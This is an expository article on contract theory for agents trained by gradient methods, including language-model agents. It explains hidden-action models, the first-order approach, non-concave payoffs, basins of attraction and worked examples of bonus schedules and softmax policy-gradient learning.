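# Contracts for gradient-trained agents with non-concave payoffs

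## Contracts, best responses and gradient steps

In economics, a contract is a rule that one party, the principal, fixes in advance for paying another party, the agent, in order to influence what the agent does. Economists developed the theory with people and firms in mind, but the agent need not be human. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) opens with a brand that pays a social-media influencer, then turns to a marketing program built on a language model. The program's customer might pay according to profit or audience engagement instead of by the token.

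Economists usually assume that the agent works out and takes its best response, the action that pays it most under the contract. A program trained by gradient methods instead starts with some behaviour and changes it in small steps, each in the direction that locally raises its payoff. Both kinds of agent reach the same action if the payoff has a single peak, but they may not if it has several peaks or long flat stretches. A contract that is optimal for an agent that best-responds can then lead a trained agent to an action the principal never intended.

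### The hidden-action problem

In the standard model the agent picks one of several actions. Action $i$ costs the agent $c_i$ and produces outcome $j$ with probability $q_{ij}$. The principal cares about the outcome and can observe it, but cannot observe the action, so a bad result may come from a lazy agent or an unlucky one. Payments therefore have to depend on outcomes. A contract is a list of payments $t_j$, one per outcome, and the agent's payoff from action $i$ is its expected payment minus its cost:

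$$u(i) = \sum_j q_{ij}\,t_j - c_i$$

The model usually has two side conditions. Limited liability means that every $t_j$ is at least zero, so the principal can withhold pay but cannot fine the agent. Participation means that the agent must do at least as well as by walking away. Dütting and colleagues build this in by giving the agent one action that costs nothing, while *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) has the agent opt out when no action offers a non-negative expected payoff. The difference is small for a person, but a trained program can reach zero effort through small steps, whereas it can refuse only if someone has built that in as a separate option.

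In an example from Dütting and colleagues, three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. Idling costs the agent nothing and always produces the outcome worth 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and produces the other two outcomes with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and produces the best outcome with probability 5/6, and otherwise the outcome worth 1. Under payments of 0, 1 and 3, moderate effort gives the agent a payoff of 1 and high effort only 2/3, so the agent chooses moderate effort and the principal nets 2. The optimal contract pays 0, 0 and 3, which makes high effort a best response and nets the principal 3.5. The best linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the reward, nets the principal 3.

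Under that optimal contract, though, moderate and high effort both give the agent exactly 1/2. Theorists assume that the agent breaks such ties in the principal's favour, because a tiny extra payment would be enough to break them. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contracting with a Learning Agent* that, in a similar three-action example, the best fixed contract must leave the agent indifferent between two actions, since otherwise the principal is overpaying. The tie is harmless if the agent computes best responses, but an agent that follows the slope of its payoff gets no push from one tied action towards the other, and only a tiny push if the principal adds a tiny bonus.

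Often the agent chooses from a continuum, such as hours or computing time. Write $x$ for that choice and $u(x)$ for expected payment minus cost. A contract satisfies global incentive compatibility at the intended choice $x^*$ if

$$u(x^*) \ge u(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

and local incentive compatibility if the slope there is zero:

$$\frac{du}{dx}(x^*) = 0.$$

The local condition is much easier to use because it replaces an inequality for every alternative with a single equation. The first-order approach designs a contract using the local condition in place of the global one. This is valid only under certain conditions, which economists took some time to identify. Incentive compatibility is still usually defined by the global condition, even when agents do not best-respond. For example, *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) trains both principal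 and agents by gradient steps but defines incentive compatibility through the agent's best response.

### Small steps uphill

Suppose there are several agents, and agent $i$ controls $x_i$. Under gradient play all of them update at once by the rule

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \eta_i\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x(t)\bigr),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the step size and $x(t)$ collects everybody's current choices. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, write the same rule for agents that minimise costs, with a minus sign. They also treat the noisy version, in which each agent has only an unbiased estimate of its slope. That version is closer to real training.

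An agent's best response depends only on the contract and the other agents' actions, so its own previous position is irrelevant. A gradient step uses only the slope at the agent's current position, so a higher peak farther away does not affect it. Under gradient steps, the result therefore also depends on the agent's starting point and speed, which do not appear in the textbook model.

How much they matter depends on the shape of the payoff. A payoff is concave in the agent's own choice if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The slope then never rises as the choice increases, so any point of zero slope is a global maximum, and suitably small uphill steps lead towards it. A non-concave payoff may have two peaks, or a single peak with a nearly flat approach.

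For a concrete two-peaked case, let effort run from 0 to 10, with a payoff of zero at zero effort and the slope

$$\frac{du}{dx} = -\tfrac{3}{64}(x-2)(x-4)(x-8).$$

The agent's payoff rises to a low peak of about 2.3 at effort 2, dips to 2 at effort 4, and rises to a high peak of 4 at effort 8. The principal wants effort 8, and an agent that computes its best response chooses it immediately. A gradient agent with step size 0.1 that starts at effort 4.1 also gets there, but it needs about sixty steps just to reach 5 because the payoff is almost flat near the dip. If it starts at 3.9, it moves down to 2 and stays there.

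### Where non-concave payoffs come from

One source is technology, since some effort achieves nothing until there is enough of it. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that answers questions with a language model, pays for each token (unit of text) the model produces, and receives a share of the value of its accuracy. Reasoning models spend some "burn-in" tokens before accuracy rises above zero. Sreenivas and Larson fitted an accuracy curve with this threshold to six open-weight models on two benchmarks and found burn-ins of 134 to 1,009 tokens.

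Their fitted values for one small reasoning model on mathematics problems are a burn-in of 982 tokens, an accuracy ceiling of 75 per cent and a price of 0.005 per token. With a reward share of one half, the agent's payoff falls steadily from zero to about −4.9 at the end of the burn-in, then climbs to about 15 near 3,200 tokens. An agent that began at 600 tokens and followed the slope would therefore cut its effort to zero. The agents that Sreenivas and Larson trained avoided this, and mostly learned to switch models at reward shares within 10 to 15 per cent of the predicted ones. But they used a bandit algorithm, which tries budgets from a grid of 21 and records the payoffs. It can therefore try distant budgets, which a gradient step does not do.

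Option-like pay, which is zero below a target, creates a similar landscape through the contract itself. Suppose output is noisy and the agent earns a bonus if it reaches the target. The chance of the bonus is then an S-shaped function of effort that is almost flat far below the target, steep near it, and flat again above it. For an agent far below the target, working slightly harder costs more than it adds to expected pay. The optimal contract in the three-action example, which pays only for the top outcome, has this form.

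In the extreme case, the slope is zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes, and rewarded only correct answers. The model never produced one, so the reward and the gradient were always zero and the model did not improve. Three more elaborate algorithms, chosen because they address sparse rewards, also failed. All four algorithms succeeded on a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the untrained model was already right about 20 per cent of the time. Adding graphs of intermediate size to the training data eventually allowed the model to learn the hard task, with no change to the reward rule or the algorithm.

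Rewarding partial success, which looks like the obvious fix, can also keep an agent from learning the whole task. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained a language model to satisfy two constraints, such as beginning a response with a verb. One rule gave half the reward for each constraint met, and the other gave a reward only when the response met both. If the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, partial reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. Both rules tended to work when the starting abilities were similar, and in some unequal cases only partial reward succeeded. Neither rule therefore seems safe without some knowledge of the agent's starting abilities.

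Part of the explanation is the way a trained program turns parameters into choices, and this is a source of non-concavity even when the contract and the technology are perfectly simple. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability. Neural networks commonly produce these probabilities by the softmax formula, under which action $a$ with score $\theta_a$ has probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

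The expected payoff is an average of the actions' payoffs weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear, and therefore concave, in those probabilities. But training adjusts the scores that determine the probabilities, and the expected payoff need not be concave in the scores. With two actions that pay 1 and 0, for example, the expected payoff is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the first action's score minus the second's. This function is convex when $z$ is negative.

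Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out what this does to training. The slope of the expected payoff in the score of action $a$ is

$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(u(a) - \bar u\bigr),$$

where $\bar u$ is the current average payoff. An action that the agent rarely takes gets a weak push, however good it is. In their demonstration three actions pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that starts with probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 per cent is close to the optimum after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities change places, the second-best action at first gets more than four times the push of the best one, and the agent needs over 7,000 steps to get away from it.

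However, Mei and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and a separate score for every action, training always approaches the optimum eventually, so here non-concavity slows training but does not change the final result. The guarantee weakens when actions share parameters, as they do in any neural network. Shang and colleagues show that training may never reach the best output if its features and those of a mediocre output point in opposing directions. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) adds that shared features may be unable to represent some policies well.

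### Resting points, equilibria and basins

A stationary point is a joint choice at which every agent's own slope is zero, so gradient play does not move. In the two-peaked example above, which has a single agent, the stationary points are the efforts 2, 4 and 8. An agent can also stop at the edge of its range if the slope there points outwards, as it does at zero tokens in the burn-in example. Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek (2026) use the term "first-order Nash equilibrium" for both cases in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games*.

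A Nash equilibrium is a joint choice from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone, however large the change. Some writers call it global to distinguish it from a local Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no agent gains from a small change to its own choice. Efforts 2 and 8 are both local equilibria, but only 8 is global. Effort 4 is neither, although it satisfies local incentive compatibility, as efforts 2 and 8 do.

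An attractor is a point or cycle that gradient play approaches from all nearby starting points, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to it. With small steps, efforts 2 and 8 are attractors. The low peak's basin is all efforts below 4, and the high peak's is all efforts above 4. An intended equilibrium is reachable if its basin contains the agents' starting point.

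Isolated peaks and attracting points are the same thing for one agent with a smooth payoff, but they can differ when there are several agents, because each agent's payoff landscape shifts as the others move. Kosohorská and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose a number between 0 and 1. The first receives the squared distance between the numbers and the second loses the same amount, so the first gains by moving away and the second by moving closer. Whenever the numbers are equal, both slopes are zero and gradient play stops, yet the first agent would gain by a step of any size. The game has no local Nash equilibrium.

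*On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) lists local Nash equilibria as always existing. This contradicts the statement above only because the paper uses a weaker, first-order definition, which tolerates a gain of the order of the square of the step. In the chasing game, a step of size $\delta$ away from equal numbers gains exactly $\delta^2$, so a point of equal numbers is a local Nash equilibrium under the paper's definition but not under the stricter one used here.

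A designer who wants trained agents to settle at a particular point therefore has three questions to answer.

1. Is the intended point an equilibrium under the contract? Classical contract theory deals with this one, and the answer depends only on payoffs. In the two-peaked example effort 8 passes and effort 2 fails.
2. Does the point attract? That depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs, and with several agents, as Mazumdar and colleagues show, there are equilibria that do not attract and attractors that are not equilibria.
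3. Does training start in its basin? Here the answer depends on what the agent was like before the contract applied to it, which the principal may neither control nor know. Effort 8 is an equilibrium and an attractor, and an agent that starts at 3 will still never get there.

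## Economic theory of one agent: when the local condition is enough

When the agent chooses effort from a continuum, global incentive compatibility imposes infinitely many constraints. Ke and Ryan (2018) add in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems* that the contracts and actions satisfying these constraints may form a non-convex set, which is hard to optimise over. Since the 1970s, economists have mostly avoided both difficulties by using the first-order approach.

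In their standard model, output $y$ has density $f(y\mid x)$ when the agent's effort is $x$, the principal pays $t(y)$, and the agent's payoff is

$$u(x) = \int v(t(y))\,f(y\mid x)\,dy - c(x).$$

The function $v$ is the agent's utility of money. It is usually concave, which makes the agent risk-averse, whereas the agents in the examples so far cared only about expected pay. If zero slope is the only incentive constraint, a risk-neutral principal's cheapest contract has a simple form. At every output where pay is above its minimum,

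$$\frac{1}{v'(t(y))} = \lambda + \mu\,s(y), \qquad s(y) = \frac{f_x(y\mid x^*)}{f(y\mid x^*)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the multipliers on the participation constraint and the zero-slope condition. The score $s(y)$ is the proportional change in the likelihood of output $y$ when the agent works slightly harder. Pay therefore rises with $s(y)$, which measures how strongly the output indicates effort.

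The agent's payoff has zero slope at any best response strictly inside the agent's range. The relaxed problem, which keeps only this local condition, therefore admits every contract that the original problem admits for such an effort, and usually some others. Its solution looks at least as good for the principal. If $x^*$ is the agent's best response to that solution, the solution also solves the original problem, and economists call the first-order approach valid. If not, the principal has designed a contract for an action that a best-responding agent will not take. Early papers mostly assumed validity. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) quotes Bengt Holmström's regret in 1979 at having to leave the question open.

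### A counterexample

Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, a paper that had circulated since 1975, showed that the approach can give the wrong answer. In his example the principal sets a bonus $t$ and the agent picks a number $x$. The agent's payoff is

$$u(x) = t\,e^{-(x+1)^2} + e^{-(x-1)^2},$$

and the principal's is $-(x-1)^2-(t-2)^2$. The principal would thus like an action of 1 and a bonus of 2. But the agent's payoff has one peak near $x=1$, with a height of about 1, and another near $x=-1$, with a height of about $t$. Once the bonus exceeds 1, the peak on the wrong side is the higher one.

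Kirkegaard (2012) calculates the relaxed and correct contracts in *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems*. The relaxed problem selects $x = 0.895$, for which the zero-slope equation gives a bonus of about 1.99. If the agent took that action, the principal would lose only 0.01. But the agent gets 1.04 there and 2.01 at $x=-0.98$, so a best-responding agent chooses $-0.98$ and the principal's payoff is $-3.92$. The correct contract has a bonus of exactly 1 and an intended action of 0.957, and it gives the principal $-1.00$. At that bonus, the agent's payoff has equally high peaks at 0.957 and $-0.957$, so the agent is indifferent between them.

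The relaxed problem does not yield a contract close to the correct one, and *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains why. As the bonus passes 1, the agent's best response jumps from one peak to the other, while the curve of zero-slope points continues smoothly. The correct contract is at the jump, but a search that uses only the zero-slope condition does not stop there, because the principal could still gain by moving further along the curve. The paper's solution is to consider only one direction from the jump. For bonuses up to 1 and actions above 0.5, zero slope and best response coincide, and the correct contract is optimal within that region. The paper extends this idea to a large class of principal-agent problems. The method seems more useful for recognising an optimum than for finding one, since defining the region requires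 knowing where the jump is.

In this example the relaxed problem's solution is a local maximum of the agent's payoff, but it can also be a local minimum, because the slope is zero there too. Ke and Ryan use an example in which the agent's payoff is $-ta-(a^2-1)^2$ for an action $a$ between $-2$ and 2, and the principal's is $ta-2a^2$. One solution of the relaxed problem is $t=3/2$ and $a=1/2$. The second derivative of the agent's payoff there is $4-12a^2=1$, which is positive, so the intended action is a local minimum. Any small disturbance would move a gradient agent away from it.

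### Conditions that make the payoff concave

The approach is safe if the agent's payoff is concave in effort under the contract that the relaxed problem selects. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, called the approach "generally invalid" and gave two conditions that together suffice:

1. The monotone likelihood ratio condition: the score $s(y)$ never falls as output rises, so higher output is always better evidence of effort.
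2. The convex distribution function condition: for every output level $y$, the probability $F(y\mid x)$ of ending at or below $y$ is convex in effort.

The likelihood condition makes pay rise with output, by the formula above. Any rising pay schedule is a sum of small bonuses, each earned if output passes some threshold. The chance of passing a threshold is $1-F(y\mid x)$, which the distribution condition makes concave in effort. The agent's expected utility from pay is then a sum of concave functions, and subtracting a convex cost leaves it concave. Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, quotes Rogerson's description of the distribution condition as "a form of stochastic diminishing returns to scale".

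Few familiar distributions satisfy this condition. Normally distributed output with a mean set by effort does not, because the probability of earning a bonus is then the S-shaped function of effort described earlier, which is convex at low effort.

Ian Jewitt's 1988 conditions relax the requirement on the distribution but add one on the contract. In Kirkegaard's account, only the integral of $F$ up to each output level has to be convex in effort, but the agent's utility from pay must be concave in output as well as increasing. To get such a contract, Jewitt assumes that the score is increasing and concave in output, and that $v(t)$ is a concave function of $1/v'(t)$. Logarithmic utility satisfies the condition on $v$, as does $t^\beta$ for $0 < \beta \le 1/2$.

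A concave rising schedule is a stack of capped piece rates, each of which pays per unit of output up to some cap $k$. For a given $k$, expected capped output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(y,k)] = k - \int_{-\infty}^{k} F(y\mid x)\,dy,$$

which Jewitt's distribution condition makes concave in effort. Normal output passes this test: raising the mean adds to capped output, but less and less as the cap comes to bind more often.

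Jewitt's argument fails for option-like pay. A schedule that is flat at zero up to a target and rises afterwards bends upwards at the target, and no sum of capped piece rates has that shape. Rogerson's argument still holds, since it works for any rising schedule, but only for the few distributions that satisfy his condition. John Conlon, whom Azevedo and Wolff quote, took the argument's generality across schedules as a sign of how restrictive the condition is. Neither result therefore covers normally distributed output with option-like pay.

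Letting the principal impose fines, so that pay need not flatten at zero, does not solve the problem either. With normal output and logarithmic utility, the score falls without limit as output falls, so the pay formula eventually gives a negative value of $1/v'$, which is impossible. Azevedo and Wolff point out that the relaxed problem then has no solution.

### Solving the problem when the approach fails

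Mirrlees proposed restoring some of the missing constraints. He required that the agent's payoff have zero slope at the intended effort, and that the agent not gain by switching to any other effort where the slope is zero. These constraints are enough because the agent's best effort is always one of these points, apart from complications at the ends of the range. In principle, though, using them requires knowing every stationary point under every possible contract. Ke and Ryan reduce the list to a single constraint, given the monotone likelihood ratio condition. For each intended effort, they find the most damaging alternative, then the best contract that deters it. When the participation constraint does not bind, they must also work out how much utility the optimal contract leaves the agent.

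Azevedo and Wolff do something similar by computer. Their algorithm solves the relaxed problem, then searches the agent's whole range of actions for the best deviation. If the agent would gain from that deviation, the algorithm adds a constraint against it and repeats the process. A run takes 3 to 14 milliseconds in their benchmarks, so global incentive compatibility is quick to check, at least when effort is a single number and the principal knows the distributions.

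In *Moral hazard and the spanning condition without the first-order approach*, Kirkegaard (2017) first identifies the efforts that some contract can make a best response, then applies the first-order approach to those alone. He considers the case where effort $x$ sets the weights on two technologies, $p(x)$ on one and $1-p(x)$ on the other, so expected utility from pay is linear in $p(x)$ under every contract. If effort is measured by its cost and raises $p$, an effort strictly between the lowest and highest possible levels can be a best response only if a straight line touches the graph of $p$ at that effort and never falls below the graph.

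The 2012 paper has a small example with two outcomes, worth 5 and 9.4 to the principal. The good outcome has probability $x+\tfrac12(x^2-x^3)$, where effort $x$ runs from 0 to 2/3. The agent's utility of pay is its square root, and its outside option is worth 2. The relaxed problem's solution has an effort of 0.464, but under that contract the agent gets 2 from the intended effort and about 2.007 from doing nothing. This small gain is enough to make the agent idle, which leaves the principal with 0.97, less than the 1.00 from a flat wage with no effort required. Contracts can induce only zero effort or efforts of at least 1/2, and Kirkegaard finds that 1/2 is optimal. It nets the principal 1.03, and the agent is again exactly indifferent, this time between the intended effort and none.

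### Tough and generous contracts

The leading example in Azevedo and Wolff (current version September 2026) combines normally distributed output with option-like pay, a case the older conditions do not cover. Output has a mean equal to the agent's effort and a standard deviation of 50,000 dollars. The agent has initial wealth of 50,000 dollars and logarithmic utility of final wealth. Effort of $x$ thousand dollars lowers utility by $x^2/30{,}000$, so effort of 100,000 dollars lowers it as much as losing about 28 per cent of final wealth. Pay cannot be negative. Where the first-order approach is valid, the optimal contract pays nothing up to a strike level of output and a constant share of output above it.

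They solve the example for a range of reservation wages. A reservation wage is the sure payment that the agent values as much as its outside option. The approach fails at minus 1,000 dollars and holds at every positive reservation wage they show. At minus 1,000, the reservation wage does not constrain the principal, because the agent can idle under any non-negative pay schedule and still keep its 50,000 dollars, so the principal can be as tough as it likes.

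A tough contract starts paying only at outputs fairly close to the intended effort. High outputs are the strongest evidence of effort, and the principal cannot fine the agent for low ones, so paying only for high outputs is a cheap way to make slightly more effort worthwhile. But an agent that gives up loses only an uncertain bonus and saves the whole cost of effort, so its payoff has a second peak near zero effort. If the principal relied on the local condition alone, it would offer a contract that makes this second peak the higher one. The correct contract concedes just enough to the agent to make the two peaks equal, which leaves the agent indifferent between the intended effort and almost none. Its pay schedule is also visibly curved above the strike instead of straight.

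If the agent has a better outside option, the strike must be lower to give it more utility at the intended effort. Lowering the strike raises both peaks in the agent's utility, but the one at the intended effort rises faster and soon becomes the highest.

The main theorem generalizes this for a fixed intended effort. Under its conditions, the first-order approach is valid for every reservation utility above some threshold, up to the highest level at which the relaxed problem can be solved. The relaxed problem then has essentially one solution. In the version for general utility functions, the agent must be at least moderately risk-averse, and the cost of effort must be strictly convex throughout. There must also be a large enough set of low-score outputs whose likelihood is convex in effort over the agent's whole range of effort, so that more effort makes these outputs rarer, but with diminishing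 returns. In the example, if effort can be as low as zero, that set is every output below −$50,000. A separate version for logarithmic utility compares the curvature of the distribution with that of the cost, and normally distributed output satisfies its condition.

The proof has three steps.

1. The strike must move into the set of bad outputs. As reservation utility rises, so does typical pay, and the agent loses more utility when pay drops to zero. If a sizeable range of low outputs still paid zero, the incentive to work would exceed the marginal cost of effort at $x^*$, and the slope there could not be zero.
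2. In the set of bad outputs, pay is below its typical level and likelihood is convex in effort. These outputs can only make the agent's payoff more concave.
3. The remaining outputs could still bend the payoff upwards. With enough risk aversion this effect shrinks as typical pay rises, until the curvature of the cost outweighs it.

Azevedo and Wolff prove that when reservation utility is high enough, the agent's payoff is concave over the whole range of effort, and its only peak is at the intended effort. This is stronger than showing that the local condition is enough.

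The theorem does not specify how high the reservation wage must be, so they computed 25 specifications, covering eight output distributions and several degrees of risk aversion. Except with Student-t output, the approach held at every reservation wage above a threshold, and the threshold was at most slightly above the wage that a principal would offer an agent with no outside option. They deliberately included Student-t output because its fat tails make an extremely low output weak evidence of low effort, which leaves the required set of bad outputs empty. The approach often fails in that case, and it can also fail for risk-neutral agents even when the distribution is well behaved.

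These results are consistent with the older view that validity is rare. Earlier researchers looked for conditions that guarantee validity at every reservation utility. Any such condition must exclude the normal-logarithmic example, because the approach fails there when the agent's outside option is poor. In practice, the theorem is limited because it holds the intended effort fixed, whereas a principal that also chooses the effort tends to ask for less as the outside option improves, and in the limit may ask for the minimum.

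### The highest peak and the only peak

All of these results assume that the agent best-responds, so applying them to a gradient agent takes an inference, though a fairly direct one. When the approach is valid, the intended peak is the highest, which is all that matters to an agent that compares every effort. But Azevedo and Wolff stress that the approach can be valid even when the agent's problem has several local maxima. A gradient agent that starts near idleness can then stay there under a valid contract.

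In the example, raising the agent's utility first makes the intended peak the highest and later removes the other peak. If the agent best-responds, the principal has no reason to raise its utility further once the intended peak is the highest. With a gradient-trained agent, though, it may be worth paying more to remove the other peak, depending on where the valley lies and where training starts. Checking this requires a separate calculation for each contract.

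Conversely, an invalid contract can work. In Mirrlees's example with a bonus of 1.99, the intended action of 0.895 is a local maximum of the agent's payoff, and the local minimum beside it is at about 0.36. A gradient agent that starts at 0.5 therefore climbs to 0.895 and gives the principal $-0.01$, whereas the correct contract, with a bonus of 1, would give $-1.00$. If the agent starts at $-0.5$, both contracts fail, and the correct one does worse ($-4.83$ against $-3.92$). But an invalid contract can work only if the intended action is a local maximum, and in Ke and Ryan's example it is a local minimum.

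Two of the theorem's conditions also look doubtful for trained programs. A program usually has no outside option, so the principal does not have to be generous, and the cheapest contract is likely to be a tough one. A program trained to maximise expected payment is also risk-neutral, which the theorem does not allow. A designer could get round both problems by choosing the reward schedule directly, since the agent's payoff landscape depends on the contract only through $v(t(y))$. If the program's reward is the logarithm of the wealth a person would have under a generous contract, the landscape is the same as the person's, provided the program's cost of effort is the same.

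## Worked calculations: whether training reaches the intended effort

If a contract is simple enough, one can calculate exactly which starting points lead a gradient agent to the intended effort. The three examples below are toy cases, not taken from the literature, and a reader can check the numbers by hand or with a short program. Training steps are small enough to treat learning as continuous motion at a speed equal to the payoff's slope, so one unit of time is 100 steps of size 0.01.

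### A bonus for success

Suppose an agent chooses effort $a$ between 0 and 1 and succeeds with probability $3a^2-2a^3$, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Effort costs $0.9a$, and the principal pays a bonus $w$ for success. The agent's payoff and its slope are

$$u(a) = w(3a^2-2a^3) - 0.9a, \qquad \frac{du}{da} = 6w\,a(1-a) - 0.9.$$

If $w$ is below 0.6, the slope is negative everywhere. Above that, it is zero at two efforts,

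$$a = \tfrac12 \pm \sqrt{\tfrac14 - \tfrac{0.15}{w}}.$$

The lower stationary point is a local minimum and the upper one is a local maximum. Training that starts near zero effort also converges to zero, because the slope there is $-0.9$ under every bonus.

A best-responding agent compares the payoff at the peak with the payoff from zero effort, which is zero. At $w = 0.8$, the peak is at effort 0.75 and the two payoffs are equal, because the expected bonus of 0.675 just covers the cost of effort. So 0.8 is the lowest bonus that gets a best responder to work. Under the same contract, a gradient agent works only if its initial effort is above 0.25.

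| Bonus | Start must exceed | Effort settles at | Expected pay there | Agent's payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.46 | −0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 1.67 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 0.81 |

An agent that starts at effort 0.10 has a payoff slope of $0.54w-0.9$, so the bonus $w$ must exceed 1.67 for training to raise its effort. That is more than twice the bonus a best responder needs. If the agent starts at exactly zero effort, no bonus is enough, because the success curve is flat there and the bonus doesn't affect the slope.

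The first row of the table shows the opposite case. At a bonus of 0.65, a best responder quits because working would give it a payoff of $-0.12$. But a gradient agent that is already working hard stays near effort 0.64, because any small reduction would lose it more in expected bonus than it would save in effort.

### Paying more for a while

The principal can exploit this by starting with a high bonus and cutting it later. Suppose the agent starts at an effort of 0.10 and the principal sets the bonus at 2. Effort reaches 0.40 after about 0.33 units of time. If the principal then cuts the bonus to 0.65, effort keeps rising to 0.64, because 0.40 is above the new valley at 0.36. If the principal makes the cut when effort is only 0.35, effort falls to zero. A first-stage bonus of 1.7 also works but takes twice as long, because the slope at the start is barely positive.

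If success is worth 1 to the principal, the principal nets 0.25 per period under the long-run arrangement, against 0.17 from a best responder at a bonus of 0.8. Part of that gain is a transfer from the agent, who is working at a loss. Guruganesh and colleagues study a harsher version, in which the principal pays for a while and then stops.

*Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization* (2014) applies the same reasoning to the adoption of services that become more valuable as more people use them. A subsidy only has to last until adoption reaches the edge of the desired basin, but if it ends sooner, adoption falls back. The planner must therefore know where the equilibria are, which are stable, and how they depend on costs and demand. The bonus example requires the same knowledge, since the cut is safe at 0.40 but ruinous at 0.35.

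The calculation so far assumes exact slopes. With noisy ones, the agent can wander across the valley, and it tends to do so sooner when the valley is shallow. The valley lies 0.1 below the peak at a bonus of 0.8, but only 0.014 below it at 0.65. For steps of 0.01 and slope estimates with a standard deviation of 1, Kramers' formula, the standard approximation for escape over a barrier, gives roughly 9,000 steps before effort falls off the peak at a bonus of 0.65, and over 100 billion at 0.8. The formula is crude for a barrier as low as 0.014, but the difference is too large for this to change the conclusion. Once effort has fallen to zero at a bonus of 0.65, the barrier to getting back is 0.13. A principal that lowers the bonus therefore saves money every period but risks losing the agent's effort for good.

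Exploration in the effort itself is a different kind of noise. If the agent tries efforts scattered around an average $m$ with standard deviation $s$, the average slope it experiences is

$$6w(m - m^2 - s^2) - 0.9,$$

which is lower than before at every $m$, at least away from the ends of the range. At a bonus of 0.65, a scatter of 0.14 removes the high peak altogether. So it would be a mistake to assume that more exploration always helps the principal.

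### A slow start with no false peak

The second example has no valley at all. An agent chooses between the intended action and one alternative, and the intended action pays $D$ more. The agent's policy is logistic, meaning that it takes the intended action with probability $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and training adjusts $z$. The slope in $z$ is $D\pi(1-\pi)$, which is always positive, so training always ends at the intended action. But the probability itself moves at the speed

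$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} = D\,\pi^2(1-\pi)^2,$$

and integrating from a starting probability $p_0$ to one half gives

$$T = \frac1D\left[\frac1{p_0} - \frac1{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right] \approx \frac{1}{D\,p_0}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.001$ and $D = 0.1$, this comes to about 10,100 units of time. Nearly nine tenths of that time goes to raising the probability of the intended effort from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. If the policy has a separate score for each action, as in the softmax formula, training takes half as long. Making the advantage $D$ ten times larger cuts the time by a factor of ten, and making $p_0$ ten times larger cuts it by nearly as much.

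Suppose the agent makes one decision per unit of time and the bonus is its only reason to prefer the intended action, so that $D$ is the bonus. The principal pays only when the agent takes that action. The principal's total expected spending until the agent reaches even odds is about 7.9, whatever the size of the bonus. A larger bonus therefore gets the agent to even odds sooner at no extra expected cost.

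The convenience depends on exact gradients, though. An agent that learns from its own trials has to take the intended action before the bonus can affect it. With a bonus of 0.1, it takes that action about 79 times before reaching even odds. With a bonus of 10, the exact-gradient calculation reaches even odds after an expected 0.8 occurrences, so in practice the agent would receive no bonus in that time in many runs.

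Adding one bad action makes things worse. Mei and colleagues showed that a softmax agent with actions paying 1, 0.9 and 0.1 can spend thousands of steps stuck on the second-best one. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why. The worst action drags the average payoff below 0.9, so the second-best action looks better than average and gets reinforced. The best action, being rare, gets only a weak push. When the agent is almost committed to the second-best action, the best one gains on it only if

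$$\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(3)} \ge \frac{r(2)-r(3)}{2\,(r(1)-r(2))},$$

where $r(1)$, $r(2)$ and $r(3)$ are the payoffs in descending order. With these payoffs the agent must take the best action at least four times as often as the worst.

The formula implies that fining the worst action makes it harder for a gradient agent to reach the best one, even though the fine does not change a best responder's choice. Mei and Osband do not draw this implication. If the principal raises the pay for the best action from 1 to 1.3, the required ratio drops from 4 to 1. If it instead fines the worst action, lowering its payoff from 0.1 to −0.7, the required ratio rises to 8.

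Mei and Osband propose changing the learning rule. They weight each action's contribution by how much better than average the action is and how rarely the agent takes it, so that rare bad actions hardly count. In the limiting case, where the rule ignores worse-than-average actions, they prove a bound on the escape time that grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the best action. However, the bound also contains the reciprocal of the probability the agent gives to everything except its current favourite. With only two actions, that probability is $p_0$ again, and the limiting rule moves slightly slower than the ordinary gradient. The method therefore removes the trap that bad actions create, but not the flatness. They also construct a case with shared parameters in which the modified rule stops at an inferior policy, though in tests on image classification with a small neural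 network it recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient.

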